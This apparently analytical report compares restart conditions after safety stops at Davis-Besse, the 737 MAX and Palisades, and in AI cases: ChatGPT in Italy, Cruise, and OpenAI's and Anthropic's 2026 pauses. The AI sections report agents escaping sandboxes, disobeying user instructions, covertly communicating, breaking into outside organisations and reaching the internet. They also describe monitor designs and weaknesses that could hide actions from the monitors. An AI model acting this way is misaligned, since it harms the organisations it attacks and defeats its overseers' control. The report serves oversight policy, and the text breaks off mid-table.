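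The NRC issued a confirmatory action letter in March 2002, set up an oversight panel in April and published a restart checklist in August. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged lid with an unused one from an unfinished plant in Michigan. This fixed the damage itself, but the checklist also covered its causes, other safety equipment, the plant's inspection and corrective action programmes, and how the organisation worked.

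This wider search uncovered serious faults unrelated to the lid. Debris in the water could have blocked the screen over the sump or damaged the pumps that inject coolant at high pressure. The interim measure that winter was to have an operator stand by to switch to another cooling system, but nobody had examined the equipment closely enough, and it might have failed even if the operator had switched on time.

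FirstEnergy's own investigation concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety. The company replaced senior managers, hired outside specialists to assess the plant's safety culture and surveyed its staff repeatedly, while NRC inspectors reviewed the work. A restart condition on safety culture is hard to close because a survey score can't prove that employees will speak up, and those who fear for their jobs may also be afraid to answer honestly. Observing how people work provides better evidence. In December 2003 an NRC team watched the operators and found weaknesses, and inspectors returned to check again before the panel recommended a restart.

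The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, two years after workers found the hole. It also ordered FirstEnergy to have outsiders assess the plant's operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture every year for five years. The panel stayed until 2005, longer than the usual one or two quarters.

The case also changed the procedure. Before the discovery, there was nothing alarming in the NRC's regular grades for Davis-Besse, so the plant's column in the Action Matrix would not have led to special oversight. On the recommendation of its Davis-Besse task force, the NRC revised Chapter 0350 in June 2005 to reflect a new ground for entry, a significant operational event. A 2006 revision covered safety culture more fully, and a 2018 revision added lessons from a later restart at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska.

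### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. The sensor's readings were wrong, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

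On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that relied on pilots to handle the fault. Airlines had three days to add instructions to the flight manual for recognising unwanted movement of the stabiliser and cutting power to its motor. The directive didn't name MCAS. The aircraft stayed in service while Boeing began to change the software.

In December the FAA estimated that about 15 crashes would follow over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. A committee of the House of Representatives published the estimate a year later. The FAA treated the directive as sufficient for the time being because a software change was coming.

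The estimate implied a low risk for the next few months. It assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, and if each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Roughly 350 aircraft flew for the four months after the directive, or about 117 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash then would have been a little over 1 per cent. But on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board. The estimate could still have been right, but it was much more likely too low.

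The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, but found the manual wheel too hard to turn at their speed. They restored the power, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures correctly. Even if they were right, the procedures were a weak safeguard, because they required a crew near the ground to diagnose the fault amid several alarms. Boeing's safety analysis hadn't tested how pilots would respond to that combination.

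China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The US grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA set conditions for the aircraft's design, its pilots and each individual aircraft.

| Level | Main conditions for returning to service |
|---|---|
| Design | MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree; it acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep; pilots can always counter it with the control column; an alert shows when the sensors disagree |
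| Pilots | Revised emergency procedures and new training, including time in a simulator |
| Each aircraft | The airline installs the new software, separates certain wires to the stabiliser, tests the sensors and makes a flight without passengers |

The wiring problem had not caused either crash. Engineers found it during the wider review, much as the search at Davis-Besse revealed the problem with the sump screen. The FAA also decided to inspect each newly built 737 MAX and issue its airworthiness certificate itself, instead of delegating the task to Boeing.

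Each aircraft needed its own conditions because, even with an approved design, a mechanic could install the software badly or a sensor could have deteriorated during 20 months of storage in a desert. Any system with many copies needs conditions for the repair itself and for each installation.

### What the interim measures assumed

Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX both kept running on interim measures that rested on a mistaken understanding of the defect.

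| | Davis-Besse | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator believed | The nozzles might be cracked | Pilots would recognise the fault and stop it with a known procedure |
| Interim measure | Cooler water, backup equipment and an operator standing by | New instructions in the flight manual |
| What was wrong with the belief | Acid had eaten through the steel of the lid | Several alarms hid the cause, and the procedure could fail at high speed |
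| What could have exposed the mistake | An inspection of the lid | Trials with ordinary crews in a simulator, with all the alarms sounding |

At Davis-Besse, the regulator accepted an interim measure instead of the inspection that would have tested its assumption. The inspection would have required shutting the plant down, which FirstEnergy wanted to avoid. Simulator trials would have been much cheaper than grounding the aircraft fleet. Anyone who proposes an interim measure could be asked to state the assumption about the defect that it depends on and what evidence would disprove that assumption. If nobody can obtain this evidence while the system runs, there is a strong argument for stopping it.

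These two disasters, or near-disasters, show that a calculation of the remaining risk can be badly wrong when it covers only the known fault. In November 2001, the NRC could estimate the danger from cracked nozzles, but not from a hole in the lid that it didn't know about. Two cases don't show how often interim measures fail, because regulators allow many of them and people rarely write about a postponed inspection that found nothing.

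### Findings that can wait until after the start

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites, uses readiness reviews to decide which work can safely be left unfinished when a facility restarts. Under its Order 425.1D, reviewers examine a nuclear facility before it starts or restarts and divide their findings into two classes. The operator must resolve pre-start findings before work begins, but can resolve post-start findings afterwards under a corrective action plan.

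The findings below are invented, for a waste treatment plant that has been shut for a year.

| Finding | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in one room can't hear the evacuation alarm | Pre-start | They might need it on the first day |
| The night shift hasn't practised dealing with a spill | Pre-start, unless the plant will run only by day at first | The shift must be ready before it handles waste |
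| Three valve labels don't match the drawings, and staff have attached correct temporary ones | Post-start | The temporary labels prevent mistakes until new ones arrive |
| Nobody can yet show that the new shift handovers work over several months | Post-start | This evidence can come only from operation |

A reviewer can ask whether the fault could cause serious harm before the operator's promised repair date. If it could, the finding is pre-start unless an interim measure controls the risk. The length of the repair shouldn't affect this decision, for the same reason it shouldn't affect a finding's severity.

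The two classes are simple enough to use at almost any facility, but as the planned start approaches, managers will ask reviewers to move findings into the post-start class. Once the facility is running, managers also have less reason to finish the work. A post-start finding therefore needs an owner, a deadline and a default, just as an interim measure does. For example, if the valve labels are still temporary after 60 days, the default could be that the plant must stop using those valves.

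### Palisades

The NRC's current restart case is Palisades, a Michigan reactor that closed in May 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. Chapter 0350, which covers plants shut down for poor performance, didn't fit because Palisades had closed permanently for other reasons. The NRC set up a restart panel in November 2023 but didn't issue a procedure for such cases, Chapter 2562, until April 2025. Until then, the panel had to work from its charter and from rules written for other situations.

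Under the new procedure, the panel keeps a list of issues that the operator must resolve before the plant returns to operation. NRC adds an issue if the panel and the regional office believe it belongs there. The procedure has no set of grounds for adding issues like the seven in Chapter 0350. The operator can send a letter declaring the plant ready, and the panel checks this claim against its inspection results.

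The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose experts advise the NRC, called the process sound in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025). It was more concerned about the steam generators, where water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils other water outside them. Inspections had found that 1,032 of the 16,438 tubes were degraded. Holtec repaired tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them, and the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* dates the final paperwork on that repair method to 30 October 2025.

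The committee warned that poor control of the water chemistry during the long closure might have made cracking more common. It wanted Holtec to allow for this uncertainty when setting the date of the next tube inspection, and it advised NRC inspectors to be especially vigilant during the first operating cycle. As at Davis-Besse, the question is how long a plant can safely run before inspectors re-examine metal that may be cracking.

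In July 2025 the NRC (2025) approved changes that let Holtec load fuel, but the NRC still had requests to review, and Holtec had further requirements to meet before startup. On 25 August 2025 the NRC moved the plant to its normal oversight system, although the reactor still held no fuel. Under Chapter 0350, that transfer would normally come one or two quarters after restart. The early transfer may make little practical difference, because inspectors continued to oversee the restart work every day.

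#### The tilted fuel assembly

Workers began to load fuel in late August 2026 but had to stop when one assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, tipped by 30 degrees after being put in place. The usual machine couldn't lift the damaged assembly, so Holtec designed a special machine and canister and asked the NRC for emergency approval to use them once, without a public hearing. WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026) reports that the company justified the hurry by saying a delay could affect its restart date.

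Some residents wanted an independent review first, because workers would lift the assembly out of the water that normally shields people from its radiation. The NRC approved the plan on 12 October after considering a possible earthquake or dropped canister, and Holtec completed the removal by 21 October. The plan worked, and leaving a damaged assembly leaning in the vessel would have been a poor alternative. But a restart date is a weak reason to skip a hearing, and Davis-Besse shows why regulators should be wary when an operator's schedule determines how long they have to examine a problem.

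According to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026), workers were ready to resume loading while Holtec and the NRC were still investigating why the assembly had tipped. Removing it fixed the immediate problem, but until the cause was known, Holtec had to rely on extra care to keep another assembly from tipping, and whether that was enough depended on the cause. By 30 November workers had loaded all 204 assemblies and closed the vessel.

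#### Staff who hesitate to report faults

NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (October 2026) concluded that employees in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, were reluctant to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. The inspectors found no violations, and most other staff felt free to speak. But quality assurance staff are supposed to find other people's mistakes, so their silence could hide faults across the plant. Managers already had information pointing to the problem, and their efforts to solve it had failed.

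The NRC decided that this need not delay the restart, citing existing safeguards such as independent checks of work and supervision. It asked Holtec for a plan within 30 days that would cover immediate measures, an independent evaluation, the extent of the problem in other departments, and a way to measure whether any changes worked. In DOE's terms, the NRC treated the problem as a post-start finding with interim measures. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, safety culture had been on the restart checklist.

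Davis-Besse had a hole in its reactor lid and managers who had put production first, while the NRC's concern at Palisades was limited to two departments. Even so, the safeguards the NRC relied on work best when the people checking are willing to report what they find. This seems a good reason to complete at least the interviews in quality assurance before the reactor starts.

According to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026), an independent team will interview staff in December, report in January and return in February. The plant's managers can't choose who is interviewed or change the findings. Holtec gives no restart date, but it has a contract to sell power by 1 March 2027.

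World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) lists the remaining steps. Holtec has to test the control and safety systems, bring the coolant to its normal temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power. If these steps go quickly, the reactor may be running by the time the team returns in February to ask whether staff now feel able to report a fault.

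## How AI systems have been stopped and resumed

AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides whether a nuclear plant can restart after a serious failure. The conditions for resuming an AI system have therefore come from whoever had the power to stop it. Italy's data protection authority set them for ChatGPT in 2023, and those for Cruise's robotaxis came mainly from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training, testing and internal use, and each set its own conditions for resuming.

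### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there.

The Garante cited the bug, but its main findings included that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting it in bulk to train a model. It also found that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and had no check to keep out children under 13, whom OpenAI's terms excluded. These findings were provisional because the Garante used its emergency powers before hearing OpenAI's side.

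OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about the findings, but it didn't yet know which measures would satisfy the Garante. They met by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante issued a list of required measures with deadlines.

| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Explain on its website how it uses personal data; let people object to this use and have false statements about them corrected or deleted; base training on consent or legitimate interest instead of a contract; ask users their age |
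| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying users' ages |
| 30 September | Have the age verification working |

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the first deadline. An official could check most of the April measures by opening the website, where OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and an age question. The condition on false statements was harder to meet. OpenAI said it couldn't yet correct the model's false output about a person, so it offered deletion instead, and the Garante let the service return. A child could click through the age question, and real age verification was what DOE would call a post-start item, due five months after the restart.

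In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to report the March 2023 bug. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years. The suspension of ChatGPT had led OpenAI to change the product within a month, probably because the company was cut off from all its users in Italy and knew exactly what it had to do to resume service.

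### Cruise in California

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise met the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, mainly on the grounds that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city.

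The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back. It set no end date for the suspension and said it would approve a return only once the DMV was satisfied that Cruise had met the requirements.

Cruise fixed the immediate fault fairly quickly. Exponent, the failure analysis consultancy, examined the crash for Cruise and found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software, and said that with the new version the car would have stayed where it was.

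The second ground for the suspension was harder to remedy. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told the authorities. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show the full video, but internet trouble had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

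Cruise returned to the Bay Area in September 2024 with a few cars driven by people, and planned to test up to five self-driving cars with safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so the driverless service never resumed and California never had to decide whether it was safe enough.

A regulator can test a software update on a track, but most of the evidence for a wider return would have come from Cruise's own records. Cruise had left the dragging out of its account to the DMV, which gave the agency good reason to doubt those records. A restart checklist for a company that has left out such facts needs evidence that the regulator can collect without the company's help.

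### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its work several times within a few months. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results.

| What stopped | Why | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' access to a long-running model, before July | The model got around limits on what it could do | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
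| Cybersecurity evaluations, about 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared internal service | The evaluations, by 8 July |
| Runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, from 20 July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Some workloads, one at a time; others were still waiting on 26 August |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, in the summer | The break-in, and the hacking ability of a coming model | Training, after two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August |
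| All training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, after 20 September | An agent in training had reached the internet | Training and internal use on 1 October, but no further training of the model involved |

#### Two early restarts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for hours or days. The model got out of its sandbox, an isolated computer on which it could run code, and then published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, wrote new tests based on such failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved.

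To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not say how many replays it ran, what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught, or what result would have kept the model switched off. The replays were also weak evidence that the safeguards would catch other failures, because they tested the safeguards on the failures that inspired them. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since the restart, which is better evidence, but only for limited and monitored use.

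The July restart went much worse. On 4 July, heavy activity by AI agents knocked out an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. But the agents had been using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. By 8 July they were doing both again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

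Another OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May, but the people leading the July response didn't understand its significance. They made a correction without finding the cause, which was the agents' behaviour as well as the faulty service. Before restarting, they could have asked why the service had been so busy.

#### The new monitoring and its cost

After OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, it shut down the container service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload separately. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, so it tightened security for Astra too.

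OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the safeguards that workloads needed to resume, including stronger sandboxes, stricter separation from the internet and a new monitoring system. In this system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

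OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. This is a substantial amount and gives some evidence that the company took the problem seriously. It also gives staff under pressure a reason to cut back the monitoring later, so the restart condition should include the monitoring's coverage, and someone should keep checking that coverage.

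OpenAI believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be right, but it comes from testing the system on a known incident. The monitors OpenAI already had didn't run on the evaluations in which the incident occurred, so the gap in July was mainly in coverage.

#### The September escape

On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

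The monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report that this caused confusion about whether staff should stop the run. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was in the most serious class, they were about two hours late under OpenAI's rule.

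OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it announced two restart conditions: confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming. Someone can check the first condition directly. The second doesn't require any particular result, so a company could meet it even if the red team kept getting out.

OpenAI's red team consisted of AI agents running on its models with the strongest hacking skills. Their findings included previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the isolated computers and ways for agents to communicate, according to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed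 what it could, reported flaws to the makers of the affected software and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out an agent finding a difficult route, or using an easy one and setting off an alarm. In the second case, safety would depend on how quickly someone stopped the run. OpenAI says it also improved its shutdown systems before restarting, which addresses the September failure more directly than further red-teaming would.

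The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Outsiders therefore could not question the evidence during the first three weeks of renewed training. Some delay is reasonable, since publishing a flaw before others have fixed it helps attackers. But OpenAI could have announced the restart and its conditions the day training resumed, without describing any flaw.

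OpenAI continues to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and has said it will do so until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards. The interim measure has no expiry date, although in this case that errs on the side of caution. OpenAI's search for earlier incidents has also extended far beyond Hugging Face, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

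#### What METR and Redwood checked

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August as a pilot for embedded evaluation. The pilot was separate from their investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, which they published on 26 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building.

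CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's programming agents act with all the permissions of the employees using them. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

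The findings have been reported as corrected, but the correction has not been verified. A patch may well work, and OpenAI has strong reasons to want it to. But after rebuilding a service in early July, OpenAI had also believed that evaluations could safely continue. The reviewers could settle the question fairly easily on a second visit by retrying what they found.

The review also isn't direct evidence for the October restart, because it covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI expanded the system during the visit and changed it again after the September escape. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The pilot's terms barred the reviewers from independently disclosing what it had removed. The reviewers expect more openness in future evaluations.

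### Anthropic's halt of evaluations and training environments

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations were misconfigured, and the earliest incidents dated to April. According to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

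These two stops need different restart conditions. For a misconfigured evaluation, someone other than the person who set it up can try to reach a computer outside the test before the model is connected. Like the bench test of a relief valve, this gives a clear answer in minutes. A training environment may be riskier because of what the model learns in it. If a model is rewarded for getting around obstacles, a sound network barrier won't stop it from doing the same later in another setting. The developer would have to test the trained model's behaviour, which is difficult.

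Halting outside tests of a model's hacking ability also keeps people outside the company from learning how dangerous it is. If the model stays in use, a long halt could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Anthropic decided for itself how to balance these risks. METR's team with employee-like access started only in October, so any check it makes of the training environments' return will come after the fact.

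### Rules for stopping and rules for resuming

Of the 12 developers' safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight have conditions for halting its development. None of the nine common elements METR identifies in the policies is a condition for resuming.

Critics argue that this leaves open the more important decision of how much risk is acceptable. A typical policy allows work to continue once safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but does not define "acceptable" in a way an outsider could test. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model at the Critical level, it requires a halt in development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also writes that standard, so it can choose one that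 ends the halt.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this criticism. In August, OpenAI let some Astra training and evaluations continue because they met the new security requirements, while many others remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the policy at the same time. The new requirements were stricter than the old ones, and tightening rules during a pause is much better than loosening them. But nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted in July which workloads would qualify in August.

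The public record also doesn't make clear who approved the restarts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but it didn't name these people in its account of the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The advisory group "may" take part, so its involvement doesn't appear to be compulsory. The leadership that would approve a restart is also responsible for the release schedule, so it may be under pressure to restart quickly.

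#### Two thresholds

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and tells other developers, who pause related work. The developers may resume only after reaching a more demanding threshold than the one that triggered the pause.

The threshold for restarting an agent should be stricter than the threshold for stopping it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer stops an agent if it exceeds its permissions in more than 2 of 1,000 test tasks. The agent's true rate is 4 in 1,000, and it fails. If it could return by committing 2 or fewer breaches in 1,000 new tasks, it would have a 24 per cent chance of passing without any repair, and about a 56 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If it had to complete the 1,000 tasks without a breach, those chances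 would fall to under 2 per cent and about 5 per cent.

Like the insurer's no-error test, the stricter threshold would also reject some good repairs unless the developer ran a larger test.

Alaga and Schuett's proposal gives the restart decision a sensible structure but leaves open what the second threshold should be for each dangerous ability. For hacking or biological weapons, a developer would need to judge the safeguards around the model as well as its scores, and there is no agreed measure of how good a sandbox is.

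#### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to prepare safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. A safety case helps set restart conditions because it shows which assumption has failed. OpenAI's own case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, so a restart would require a revised case with new evidence that the model can't reach the live internet.

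Since the restart, OpenAI has made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of these cases. An outsider would want to know how long the red team tried, what it had access to and what result would have kept training stopped. If the developer writes the case, accepts it and decides when to publish it, the public has to take most of it on trust, even if the argument is sound.

#### Would fixed conditions be out of date?

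Developers can reasonably reply that any restart condition fixed in advance would be outdated by the time it was needed. A condition written in 2024 might have required a sandbox that no model of the time could escape, but that sandbox would have done little to contain the agents of July 2026. OpenAI wrote in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and its long-running model had failed in ways that the existing tests missed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case about public policy, calling for agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as abilities grow.

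The reply is stronger against fixed scores and fixed lists of tests than against rules about who decides, who verifies the repair and when the public is told, because those rules don't depend on what the model can do. For example, a developer could promise today that someone outside the company will verify every critical fix before a restart, and the promise would still make sense for a model ten times as capable.

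An AI developer could also wait until a stop to write its detailed restart conditions, then publish them within days, once it has a rough idea of the fault and before it has any test results. The NRC does something similar under Chapter 0350, where it fixes the procedure in advance and then writes a checklist for the particular plant. OpenAI came close to publishing such conditions in September, but it would have needed to add a pass mark for the red-teaming and an outside verifier. If a new kind of fault appeared during the pause, the developer could add to the list, as happened at Davis-Besse, but it would have to give a reason for removing an item.

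This would slow developers down. If an 11-day pause grows to two months, a company may lose its lead to a rival that keeps training, and the rival may be less careful. The Alaga and Schuett scheme deals with this by having other developers pause too, but competitors may refuse, and an agreement among them could raise problems under competition law. A company acting alone can at least have its outside verifier ready before anything goes wrong, so that the check takes only days.

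### The four cases side by side

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Cruise in California | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | A public service | A public service | Training, evaluation and internal tool use | External cyber evaluations and some training environments |
| Who stopped it | The data protection authority | The DMV; Cruise then stopped its cars elsewhere | OpenAI | Anthropic |
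| Finding | Missing information, legal basis and age checks; false statements about people | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | An agent reached the internet, and the run didn't stop automatically | Models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations |
| Conditions for return | A public list with dates | Steps given to Cruise, with no end date | Confirm the repair and do more red-teaming | Anthropic's own |
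| Who checked | The authority | The DMV would have; Cruise hired its own outside reviewers | OpenAI, using its own models as a red team | Anthropic decided for itself |
| What followed | Return after four weeks; a later fine, since annulled | The driverless service never returned | Restart after 11 days, disclosed 22 days later | The training environments were paused for several weeks |

The Italian case had the clearest conditions, but it was also the easiest case, because many of the conditions concerned notices and forms. The other three involved faults that could injure people or damage other organisations' systems, and their conditions were harder for outsiders to inspect. Four cases are too few to show whether public conditions make restarts safer, but public conditions do make it possible to tell afterwards whether the operator met them.

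### A restart checklist for the claims agent

The invented insurer's problem is much smaller than OpenAI's, but the insurer can use the same eight columns as the NRC, again shown as rows. Its interim measure has expired, the agent has lost its permission to pay, and staff now release every payment by hand. Restart means the repaired agent gets that permission back for 5 per cent of claims. Days count from the start of the interim measure.

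| Column in the checklist | Payment lock | Statements in the file | Other agents | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart issue and its significance | Payments without a policy check; serious | Agent trusts a statement instead of checking; serious | Same fault elsewhere; treated as serious until someone knows | Payments continue after an alarm; treated as serious |
| Brief description | The payment system released money without proof of a check | A note such as "cover confirmed" made the agent skip the check | Other agents use the same payment system | Nobody has tested how fast the permission can be withdrawn |
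| Criterion for listing it | Finding graded serious | Cause of a serious finding | Extent of condition unknown | Needed if the repair fails |
| Who has the lead | Auditor; payments engineer | Auditor; agent's engineer | Auditor; head of claims systems | Auditor; head of operational risk |
| Status of the issue | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Status of the corrective action | Lock installed; auditor tried every route she could find and none worked | Agent changed; auditor's 300 new claims not yet run | Staff have checked 2 of 3 agents | Manual stop took 4 minutes; automatic stop untested |
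| Date of closure | Day 34 | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Audit report number | 3 | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The auditor's original finding didn't include the last issue. The insurer added it because a staged release is safe only if somebody can end it quickly, and OpenAI's September run shows that an automatic stop may fail the first time anyone needs it. To test the stop, staff trigger a false alarm on a test account and measure how long payments continue.

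The insurer plans to prove with real claims after the restart that errors stay within the 0.2 per cent limit, so that limit is not on the list. The rate at which the agent wrongly refuses valid claims and the auditor's effectiveness check three months later are left off for the same reason. All three are post-start items, each with an owner and a date.

The head of operational risk approves the restart once all four issues have a closure date and a report number. Releasing 20,000 payments by hand takes about 1,000 staff hours a month, so the claims manager will probably ask to restart while one issue still lacks a date or report number. He can propose moving that issue to the post-start list, but he must write down what could go wrong before its new deadline, and the auditor's reply is recorded beside his explanation.

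## Unfixed findings and the power to compel a fix

The insurer has a good reason to finish its repair, because its staff must release every payment by hand until every issue on the restart checklist is closed. But most audited organisations keep running while their findings are open, so they may lose nothing by delaying. To discourage delay, one American regulator threatens to publish the faults of audit firms, and another stopped a large bank from growing.

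### A year to keep a criticism private

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspection reports have a public part about individual audits and a second part with any criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as how it trains staff and reviews their work. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the Board withholds the second part at first, but publishes the criticisms if the firm doesn't address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. PCAOB's *Remediation Spotlight* traces this rule to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the Board can't choose to publish the full report immediately.

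During the year, the firm looks for the root cause, changes its quality control and sends the evidence to the PCAOB's director of inspections. The director tells the firm whether to expect a favourable recommendation and, if not, why. The Board then decides. The PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, which the Board has not adopted, lists good and bad signs for each of the five criteria that staff apply. The table applies these criteria to an invented firm whose auditors accepted clients' property valuations without testing the assumptions.

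| Criterion | Would probably count in the firm's favour | Would probably count against it |
|---|---|---|
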